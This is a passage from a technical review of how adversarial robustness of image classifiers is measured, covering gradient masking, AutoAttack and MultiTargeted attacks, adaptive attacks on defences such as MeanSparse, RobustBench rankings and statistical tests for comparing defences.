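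None of the five warning signs of gradient masking appeared on the four worst-affected defences either. Multi-step PGD beat the single-step and black-box attacks, an attack with no perturbation limit succeeded on every image, and random sampling, at 100,000 samples per image, found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. SPSA's success rate on the adversarial interpolation network was only 24.80%, which made the defence look robust, but it rose to 40.30% when Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-phase loss from MD. A gradient-free attack is therefore a poor check on PGD if both maximise the same misleading loss.

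### Label smoothing and recent fast-training methods

Three of the worst-affected defences use label smoothing, which lowers the true class's target probability from the usual 1 and spreads the remainder evenly over the classes. Ma and colleagues suspect that this makes the wrong-class logits nearly uniform and less sensitive to changes in the image. The gradients of those logits would then shrink, and the true-class part would dominate the margin loss.

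To test this, they trained the same network architecture with and without smoothing:

| Training | PGD | MD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing appears to improve the adversarially trained network's adversarial accuracy by 5.83 points under PGD, but lowers it by 0.16 points under MD. The whole apparent improvement therefore comes from PGD overestimating accuracy, and a defence paper that added smoothing to its training recipe and tested only with PGD would have reported it as progress. Ma and colleagues also attribute such overestimates to training methods that stop each attack at a fixed loss or margin, or that suppress the network's input gradients, but they didn't test those causes separately.

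Label smoothing is still in use. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compare fast adversarial training methods, most of which save time by training on single-step attacks instead of multi-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, they train every method with the same architecture, schedule and smoothing factor (0.4), and average the results over three runs. They test with PGD of up to 50 steps (PGD-50) and with AutoAttack, whose result was within one image of MT's on both challenge networks.

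Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, ran their own fast-training method under the same protocol. The method uses single-step attacks whose shape depends on how concentrated the gradient is. The version listed below adds a noisy starting point and a penalty for inconsistent logits. The other rows come from the benchmark.

| Training method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Difference |
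| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.53 |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 |
| Mehouachi and Jabari, extended version | 56.12% | 49.62% | 6.50 |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 |

The extended version has the highest PGD-50 accuracy of all the methods, 1.95 points above multi-step PGD with weight averaging, but under AutoAttack it is 0.87 points below that baseline. LIET goes from 1.80 points above the same baseline to 0.50 below. SSAT has the largest reversal, from 5.15 points above plain multi-step PGD to 6.00 below.

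These differences show that the amount by which PGD overstates adversarial accuracy varies greatly between defences, even when the architecture and training schedule are the same. They don't isolate what MT would add, because AutoAttack also changes the loss, the step-size rule and the type of attack.

Giving every method the same amount of label smoothing may not add the same slack to each, so smoothing could favour some methods, contrary to what Pan and Yao argue. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial training partly counteracts the imbalance, and they attribute this to training images that attacks have pushed towards particular wrong classes. Single-step attacks do this less effectively, so fast-trained networks may keep more of the imbalance. Consistent with this, the two methods that train on multi-step PGD have the smallest differences of the benchmark's 21 methods, but a direct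 test would need the same networks trained without smoothing.

The way the benchmark chooses its final networks could add to the problem. From each training run, it keeps the version with the highest accuracy under 10 steps of PGD on held-out images. This favours robust networks, but also networks whose weaknesses PGD fails to find.

An even larger difference in Mehouachi and Jabari's results needs more caution. Their basic method on a wider network has 51.31% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. This 8.88-point difference probably doesn't describe a single set of networks, because accuracy on unaltered images also differs, at 81.67% in one table and 79.81% in the other. A rival method in the same tables has 0.00% accuracy under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack, which could hardly happen on the same network. When both attacks were run on the same networks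 under the benchmark's protocol, the basic method scored 51.97% under PGD and 46.77% under AutoAttack, a safer estimate of the difference at 5.20 points.

### Rankings under other attacks and limits

One defence's lead over another can vary even more across a wider selection of attacks than PGD and MT. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested eight CIFAR-10 models against many attacks. At 8/255, TRADES led an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues by 8.5 points under BIM, which is PGD without the random start. It led by 4.9 points under FGSM and by only 1.2 under NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The weaker attacks left both networks with high scores and made them look more alike.

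In the same benchmark, an ensemble defence and the adversarially trained network both had 56.0% accuracy under FGSM. Under BIM, accuracy fell to 12.2% for the ensemble and 48.3% for the adversarially trained network.

Which defence ranks higher can also depend on the perturbation limit. TRADES was more robust than the adversarially trained network at a limit of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15, almost five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Dong and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one setting can't establish that one defence is better than another. They recommend plotting accuracy against both the perturbation limit and the number of attack steps.

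Such curves would expose a defence that works only at one limit or against short attacks, but they could miss imbalanced gradients, because every point on a curve uses the same surrogate loss. On the adversarial interpolation network, a PGD curve would have levelled off near 70%, about 33 points above the accuracy under MD-MT.

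## What the standard test suite adds, and what it still misses

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so an evaluator has nothing to tune. Two of the four target the wrong classes one at a time, as MultiTargeted does, so the suite already includes most of what MultiTargeted adds to PGD. On the adversarial interpolation network, adversarial accuracy levelled off near 70% under PGD. AutoAttack lowers it to 36.45%, about one percentage point below the MD-MT result.

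Adding a separate MT run to AutoAttack has lowered published CIFAR-10 scores by only 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, but attacks designed for a particular defence have lowered some AutoAttack scores by 2 to 11 points.

### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

1. APGD-CE is Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD-T is Auto-PGD on a targeted loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes.
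3. FAB-T is the targeted version of FAB, also with 100 steps for each of the nine classes.
4. Square Attack is a black-box attack with 5,000 queries to the network.

The standard suite runs each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). An image that survives every attack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Those gradient steps are about 1% of the gradient evaluations Gowal and colleagues gave MT on the challenge networks. Testing one wide 28-layer network with about 63% adversarial accuracy still took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Weaker networks take less time because fewer images reach the later attacks.

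At each step, FAB-T treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat. The untargeted version needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which is practical with ten classes but requires too much computation with a thousand.

Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to misclassification. It is in the suite mainly to catch defences whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

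### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit, or 16 on the 0–255 scale, and halves it when progress slows. It checks progress at fixed points that get closer together, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
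- the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found so far. If it halves the step size at each of the first four checkpoints, the size falls from 16 to 1 by step 70. The attack can therefore cross the whole allowed range early in the run and search near the best point later. With more steps in total, the checkpoints are further apart, so the attack explores for longer before narrowing its search.

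Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 defended models, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. They tried PGD with and without momentum, at three step sizes each. The models' average adversarial accuracy was lower under APGD than under the best PGD setting, by 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR made a larger difference, lowering the average by 5.47 points, from 54.00% to 48.53%.

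### The targeted loss compared with MT's

Like MT, APGD-T raises a target class $t$ against the true class $y$, but it divides the logit difference by a measure of how spread out the top logits are:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The numerator is MT's loss. The denominator is positive unless the top four logits are all equal, so both losses become positive when the target's logit exceeds the true class's logit.

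Suppose the true class has logit 4 and the next three classes have logits 3, 2 and 1. If the target is the class with logit 3, MT's loss is $3-4=-1$ and the targeted DLR loss is $-1/(4-1.5)=-0.4$. If a defence multiplies every logit by ten, MT's loss becomes $-10$ but the targeted DLR loss stays at $-0.4$.

The targeted DLR loss includes the fourth-highest logit in its denominator to avoid a zero gradient. With the untargeted loss's denominator, $z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}$, the numerator and denominator would cancel whenever the target was the third-highest class and the image was still correctly classified. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

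Croce and Hein chose a ratio because extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle mask the gradients of a plain logit difference. This should rarely matter for MT. Multiplying the logits by ten doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry, so sign steps are unchanged, and Adam adjusts for the gradient's size.

The denominator also has a gradient, which probably matters more in practice. While the image is still correctly classified, the numerator is negative, so the ratio also rises when the top logit increases relative to the third and fourth. APGD-T can therefore improve its loss without bringing the target logit any closer to that of the true class. Croce and Hein don't directly compare the two targeted losses. In their untargeted comparison, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better.

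### What each attack contributes

Most of the further drop in accuracy after APGD-CE comes from APGD-T. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a breakdown for a small CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially with an added penalty on logits that vary a lot within the allowed range. At the usual limit of 8/255, APGD-CE left 51.56% accuracy and APGD-T lowered this to 48.84%. FAB-T and Square did not lower it further.

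At a perturbation limit of 12/255, larger than the one used in training, APGD-T lowered adversarial accuracy by 4.12 points and FAB-T by another 0.03. Dai and colleagues take the similar scores across attacks as a sign that their penalty doesn't obscure the gradients.

Targeting can't account for all of the 2.72 points that APGD-T removed at 8/255, because the attack also switches from cross-entropy to a DLR loss. Croce and Hein come closer to isolating the effect of targeting by comparing untargeted and targeted DLR attacks on 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Targeting lowered accuracy on all of them, by 0.49 to 12.48 points, with a median of 2.75. Part of that difference comes from compute, because the targeted attack used nearly twice as much, with nine target classes against five restarts for the untargeted attack. On the network trained with unlabelled images, targeting removed 5.76 points,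 in line with the large gap between PGD and MT on that network.

On MNIST, the targeted version was weaker than the untargeted one on six of nine networks. MultiTargeted was also weaker than PGD on the larger MNIST networks, so the exception seems to come from the dataset rather than one implementation.

The other components matter on unusual defences. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under each attack run separately and under all four combined.

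| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlabelled data, 106 layers | 60.17% | 56.27% | 56.81% | 66.37% | 56.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Alternative to softmax cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
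| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Every attack except APGD-T fails badly on at least one of these networks. FAB-T left the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Across all the deterministic models, APGD-T was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while the other three were up to 59, 70 and 89 points behind.

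On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the full suite lowered accuracy by at most 0.30 points more than APGD-T alone. The six exceptions include feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training and two bilaterally trained networks, the defences on which Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients. APGD-T is therefore the best choice for an evaluator who has time for only one component, but its score alone is least reliable on defences like these six.

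### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, including some for MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For 48 of them, adversarial accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It fell by more than 10 points on 13 models and by more than 30 on eight. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at the usual perturbation limit, the median fall was 4.04 points.

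Part of the fall in accuracy may come from sampling, because some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images, but sampling can't explain falls of 30 points. Unusually heavy compute can't explain them either, since Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack's compute as similar to the average in the original evaluations.

The one score that didn't fall came from a paper that had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. It had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, three images more. The next smallest change on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a drop of 0.27 points, for the network trained with unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues had tested that network with MT and reported 56.30%.

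For networks with random components, Croce and Hein changed APGD to average 20 gradients at each point, so that the noise partly cancels, and to use only untargeted losses. Accuracy fell on all nine entries they tested, by 5.9 to 37.7 points. Cross-entropy worked best here because the attack must lower the network's confidence far enough that the image stays misclassified when the randomness changes.

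### What a separate MultiTargeted run adds

RobustBench gives two accuracies for each defence, one under AutoAttack and one under the strongest attack known to its maintainers. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from April 2026, the second figure is lower for 16 of the 99 entries. For 11 of those 16, RobustBench attributes the lower figure to a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted run by the defence's own developers.

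Adding MT lowered accuracy on these 11 networks by 0.01 to 0.13 points, with a median of 0.04, or four images. The largest drop, from 58.63% to 58.50%, was on the smallest network. The other drops were at most 0.06 points. MT's lead over tuned PGD on the challenge networks was about ten times as large as these drops, which makes sense because AutoAttack has already targeted every wrong class before MT starts.

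Even these small reductions may overstate what MT contributes. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on one of the 11 networks, and the network's measured accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points. The developers' combined evaluation also included its own run of AutoAttack, so a reduction of one or two images could come from different random starts. The leaderboard also records an outside result only when it is lower, so it would not show whether MT had failed to break additional images on other networks.

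Four images were still enough to swap two entries on RobustBench. Under AutoAttack, the network in 23rd place scores 62.80%, one image more than the 62.79% of the network in 22nd. MT lowered the 23rd-place network to 62.76%, and RobustBench ranks it by that figure. There is no MT result for the other network, which might have lost a few images as well. Developers can therefore lose a place by testing their own network more thoroughly.

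### Later versions of the per-class attack

Later attacks changed the loss, the starting direction or the choice of target. To give the early steps a better direction, GAMA-MT (2020) adds a loss term that pushes the network's output away from its output on the unaltered image. The term's weight shrinks to zero during the run, so the attack finishes on the margin alone.

Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT, orders target classes by the ratio of logit gap to gradient size. They report that it runs about five times faster than AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes per image and AutoAttack targets only nine, so a better choice of classes could find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. According to RobustBench, MALT lowered the accuracy of the leading network on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets already cover every wrong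 class, so MALT's ordering can mainly save time.

Another approach, from 2022, alternates between losses within a run, so that the attack doesn't depend on a single loss being right for the network. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses a simpler sequence. Its hybrid attack takes its initial gradient from cross-entropy and then maximises the untargeted DLR loss. An improved version, A+, first takes a few steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class, which is the lowest on CIFAR-10, until the same class stays in tenth place.

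They tested the attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps and one start, or one start per target class:

| Attack | 28-layer network | Time | 70-layer network | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 73.48% | 1,370 s |
| APGD on untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 71.61% | 1,374 s |
| Hybrid A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 70.74% | 1,372 s |
| APGD-T | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 70.73% | 9,897 s |
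| A+ and APGD-T combined | 67.25% | 2,080 s | 70.65% | 10,743 s |

Compared with untargeted DLR, APGD-T lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points on both networks but took seven times as long. A+ achieved most of that reduction on the first network and nearly all of it on the second, in the time of a single untargeted run. The order of the losses matters, since starting with DLR and finishing with cross-entropy left accuracy on the first network at 69.55%, higher than with DLR throughout.

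A+ would suit repeated checks during a defence's development. For a final score, A+ and APGD-T work best together, since A+ succeeded on four images for the first network and eight for the second where APGD-T had failed. Their combined scores are also slightly below the 67.31% and 70.69% listed on RobustBench for AutoAttack on what appear to be the same two networks.

### Defences that need their own attack

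All these variants rely on the network's gradients. If part of a defence hides or distorts those gradients, a better loss or target class may not help much, and the evaluator needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that part of the defence.

In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues try to avoid the problem by excluding networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that run an optimisation procedure for each prediction. Some defences meet these rules, yet AutoAttack still overestimates their robustness. The last column below gives the accuracy of the original network without the defence, also under AutoAttack.

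| CIFAR-10 defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Fall in points | Original network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, 94 layers | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 70 layers | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | 66.58% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | none |

MeanSparse is an operation that developers insert into a network after training. It removes small variations of an internal feature around that feature's average. For example, if the average is 2.0 and the operation flattens everything within 0.5 of it, any value between 1.5 and 2.5 comes out as 2.0. An attack that moves the feature from 2.1 to 2.3 then has no effect on later layers through that feature. The gradient through the feature is zero in this range, so it doesn't indicate that moving the feature past 2.5 would change the output.

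To get around this, the adaptive attack used both versions of APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA computes the network's output with the defence in place, but replaces the flat derivative with a usable one when computing the gradient. For instance, it can compute the gradient as if the operation left every value unchanged.

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to improve the 94-layer network's accuracy by 1.57 points, which would have put it in first place. With BPDA, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the original network, which leads the table. For the 70-layer network, an apparent gain of 1.01 points became a deficit of 2.13. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse's accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66%.

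The apparent improvement disappears in all three cases. These deficits don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network weaker, because both figures in each pair are upper bounds and the two networks were tested with different attacks.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also tested the CIFAR-100 version. Their combinations of untargeted and targeted APGD left accuracy at 44.31% or higher, about two points above the BPDA result. Correcting the gradient therefore lowered this defence's accuracy far more than refining the loss did.

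The stable neural ODE model replaces part of a network with a differential equation, which a numerical solver follows towards a stable equilibrium. If small changes to the features shrink as the solver runs, the gradients that an attack needs probably shrink too. The successful adaptive attack avoided the equation by running APGD on the original network, whose gradients work normally, and feeding the resulting images to the defended one. Combined with AutoAttack's successes, this lowered accuracy to 64.20% and eliminated the 4.70-point gain that the defence had seemed to give over the original network.

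The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the output jumps as the image changes. Square Attack did better against it than the gradient-based attacks because it doesn't need the output to change smoothly. Its random search could still get stuck, so Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times instead of once, along with one run of APGD-CE, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The defence's own paper had reported 52.4%. The smoothed-gradient attack of Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy further, but on a different network with the same defence.

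This case led Croce and colleagues to add an automatic warning to AutoAttack. It appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack scores of the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all models as potentially unreliable, but not those of MeanSparse. The absence of a warning is weak evidence that a score is reliable, because a defence can hide enough of its gradients to raise its measured accuracy by a point or two without making Square Attack's random search more effective than the gradient-based attacks.

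Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace an adaptive attack. They broke 13 published defences, all from papers that had tried to include adaptive attacks. They recommend attacking the whole defence at once, finding the part that makes the attack fail, and working around it as simply as possible. The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates an image closer to a successful attack. Cross-entropy can be inconsistent even on an ordinary network, because it can be higher for a correctly classified point than for a misclassified one.

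Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test for a new defence. Its settings are public and fixed, so developers who keep whichever design scores best under it may end up selecting designs whose robustness it overestimates.

An adaptive attack doesn't always lower accuracy much. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, and its adversarial accuracy fell only from 70.08% to 69.71% when its developers tested it with an adaptive version of AutoAttack. If a defence modifies an existing robust network, testers can attack the original network and run the resulting images through the modified one. This requires no new attack design, and it was enough to expose the weakness of the neural ODE model.

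## Deciding whether a small difference between two defences is real

Published defences often have very similar scores. In the top 50 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, 36 of the 49 gaps between neighbours are smaller than half a percentage point, and the eleven entries from rank 40 to rank 50 all lie within 0.72 points of each other. A lead that small may reflect better robustness, but it may also come from the attack, the particular test images, randomness in training, or differences in test conditions.

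### How slack changes a lead

Call the leading defence 1 and its rival 2. Adversarial accuracy is true robust accuracy $R$ plus slack, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}_1 - \mathrm{Acc}_2 = (R_1 - R_2) + (\mathrm{slack}_1 - \mathrm{slack}_2)$$

The left side is the measured lead. Equal slacks cancel, while unequal ones can change its size or its sign. Slack is never negative, which limits how far the true lead can be from the measured one:

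$$\mathrm{lead} - \mathrm{slack}_1 \;\le\; R_1 - R_2 \;\le\; \mathrm{lead} + \mathrm{slack}_2$$

The leading defence can actually be behind only if its measured adversarial accuracy is too high. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new defence is ahead at all should therefore spend most of the effort attacking that defence. To estimate the size of the lead, though, the evaluator should run the same attacks on both defences, because extra attacks on one can only lower its measured accuracy.

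Leads between defences do reverse in practice. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to give similar predictions for two differently altered copies of an image after attacking each copy. They added this consistency term to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and tested the results with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. They also compared their method with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

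| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Lead under PGD | Lead under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MART over standard training, both with consistency, wide network | +3.81 | −0.75 |
| TRADES with consistency over plain TRADES, wide network | +1.79 | +0.09 |
| TRADES with consistency over plain TRADES, small network | +1.13 | −0.31 |
| Consistency over AWP, small network | +0.99 | −1.03 |

The first three rows use the best checkpoint from each training run, and the last row uses the final checkpoint. In the first row, changing the attack changed the lead by 4.56 points. The AutoAttack deficits are small enough that some may be due to chance, but none of the four PGD leads could safely have been published as an improvement of the stated size.

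A certificate occasionally settles which of two defences is more robust, whatever the attack, but for most pairs this remains a matter of judgement. The one certified network on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24%, while attacks have reduced a bilaterally trained network's accuracy to 29.35%. The certified network is therefore ahead by at least 2.89 points on these test images, even though it labels only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.80% for the bilaterally trained network.

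### What the choice of test images adds

The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the pictures that could have been in CIFAR-10, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For an adversarial accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 44% adversarial accuracy, the standard error is 0.50 percentage points on 10,000 images and 1.57 points on 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score from 1,000 images could be off by three points.

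Hendrycks and colleagues report 52.9% adversarial accuracy under PGD with restarts on 1,000 images, while AutoAttack on the full test set leaves their network at 54.92%. PGD with restarts is unlikely to be two points stronger than AutoAttack, so those 1,000 images were probably harder than average. A two-point difference between 1,000 random images and the full set is not unusual, since it is only about 1.4 standard deviations.

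A defence's score on a subset therefore shouldn't be compared with another defence's score on the full set. Testing both defences on the same subset makes the comparison fairer, but it still uses only a tenth of the data.

Even rankings of attacks, which agree on most images, can shift between a subset and the full set. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, describe a contest in which attacks competed on 15 hidden networks, most of them for CIFAR-10. The organisers scored the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset and later on 10,000. Among the six best teams, one rose from fifth place to third and another fell from second to fourth. In the final scores, second place and sixth place were only 0.074 points apart. (Teams could enter two attacks in the last round, so a different choice of attack may explain some of the movement.)

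### The paired test

If the standard errors of two defences near 44% are calculated separately and then combined, the standard error of the difference is about 0.70 points. By that standard, a lead needs to reach 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But both defences are tested on the same images, and an image that is easy to break in one network is often easy to break in the other, so a test that takes this overlap into account is usually more sensitive.

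The standard choice is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over the test that treats the two accuracies as separate proportions. It ignores every image on which the two defences have the same outcome. Let $n_A$ be the number of images that survive only under defence A, $n_B$ the number that survive only under B, and $N$ the size of the test set. For small leads,

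$$\mathrm{lead} = \frac{n_A - n_B}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n_A + n_B}}{N}$$

and the test statistic, in the form that *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses to compare its classifiers, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_A - n_B| - 1)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose 500 images survive only under A and 450 only under B. The lead is 50 images, or 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.31 points. The statistic is $49^2/950 = 2.53$, which gives a p-value of 0.11. Two equally good defences would produce a lead at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine, so this result isn't enough to call A better.

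Now suppose 500 images survive only under A and 400 only under B. A's lead is 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.30 points. The statistic is $99^2/900 = 10.89$, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Random variation in the choice of images is then a poor explanation for the lead.

How large a lead has to be depends on how often the defences disagree. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 paper on underpowered experiments, adds that an experiment should have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect it is looking for. For 10,000 test images, the requirements work out roughly as follows:

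| Images on which the defences disagree | Smallest significant lead | True lead needed for an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.21 points | 0.29 points |
| 400 | 0.40 points | 0.57 points |
| 900 | 0.60 points | 0.85 points |
| 2,500 | 0.99 points | 1.41 points |

The first row might describe a network and a lightly modified copy of it, and the last row might describe two networks with little in common. The formula is unreliable for fewer than 25 disagreements, so an exact binomial calculation replaces it. If two networks disagree on 20 images and A is correct on 15 of them, the exact p-value is 0.04, so even a lead of 0.1 points can be significant.

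A reader can't run this test from two published accuracies, because they don't give $n_A$ and $n_B$ separately. Without the per-image results, the reader has to use the cruder figure of 1.4 points.

The test also doesn't account for errors in the attack's results. The 3.81-point lead in the table above is more than five standard errors even by the crude calculation, yet it reversed under AutoAttack. A tiny p-value under PGD shows that the PGD scores differ for reasons other than the choice of images, and unequal slack is one such reason.

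### Why two attacks on one network are different

Unlike a lead between two defences, the gap between PGD and MT on a fixed network needs no significance test. MT lowered the MadryLab network's accuracy by 46 images more than PGD did, and each of those images is a proven failure of that network. Another sample of test images might have given a larger or smaller gap, but the network would still fail on these 46.

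Sampling error matters only for predicting the gap between MT and PGD on new images, and even there it is small. PGD broke at most two images that MT missed, so the two attacks disagree on at most 50 images. The standard error of the 0.46-point gap is therefore at most $\sqrt{50}/10{,}000$, or 0.07 points. If two defences were also 0.46 points apart but disagreed on 950 images, the standard error would be more than four times as large, and the difference wouldn't be significant.

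Assuming the gap holds on other networks is riskier. Croce and colleagues noted that only 0.03 points, or three images, separated the two best attacks on the MadryLab leaderboard, and warned that some attacks may now be overfitted to the two public challenge networks. That lead is real on the leaderboard, but it is weak evidence that the attack would be stronger on other networks.

### Training the same defence again

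A defence paper usually claims that a training method is better, but a trained network is only one outcome of that method. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so a second run with a different random seed gives a somewhat different network.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, ran their defence, ADR, and standard adversarial training five times each. ADR softens the training labels with predictions from a running average of the network. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, ran eight training methods three times each. All the networks below are small ones for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

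| Training method | Attack | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training (Wu and colleagues) | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 52.60% | 0.18 |
| ADR | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 54.91% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step PGD training (Lin and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 3 | 46.95% | 0.54 |
| N-FGSM | AutoAttack | 3 | 44.43% | 0.24 |
| N-AAER | AutoAttack | 3 | 44.79% | 0.23 |
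| Grad Align | AutoAttack | 3 | 44.82% | 0.09 |

The standard deviation ranges from 0.09 to 0.65 across Lin and colleagues' eight methods, and pooling them gives 0.37. The variation looks similar in other settings. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.15 over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports a spread of 0.2 to 0.7 over three runs, using attacks that can change only a limited number of pixels.

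The difference between standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.54 for much the same kind of training probably means less than it seems to. The 0.54 comes from only three runs, which makes it a very rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.28 and 3.4. The 0.18 comes from five runs, and the true value there could plausibly be anywhere between 0.11 and 0.52.

When each method has only one trained network, variation between training runs of both methods affects the comparison. Wu and colleagues' two figures give a standard deviation of 0.22 points for the difference between single runs, and Lin and colleagues' pooled figure gives 0.52. So two methods that are equally good on average could easily differ by half a point, and sometimes by a full point.

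ADR's lead of 2.31 points is far outside that range, and its worst run beat the best run of standard training by 1.93 points, so luck in training can't explain the lead. Some of it still depends on the attack. On what appear to be the networks from the first runs, the lead was 2.33 points under PGD and 1.57 under AutoAttack. More training runs wouldn't have revealed this, because they would all have been tested with the same PGD attack.

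N-AAER is a harder case. It modifies N-FGSM, a fast method that trains on single-step attacks with added noise, by penalising training images whose loss falls when the attack should have raised it. Its lead over N-FGSM is 0.36 points under AutoAttack, with three runs each. The standard error of that difference is 0.19, and with so few runs the 95% interval extends from about −0.2 to 0.9, so this result alone is inconclusive. N-AAER was also ahead at three larger perturbation limits and at all four limits on CIFAR-100, which makes a small real advantage more likely. However, these eight comparisons aren't independent, and N-AAER's settings differed from one limit to another.

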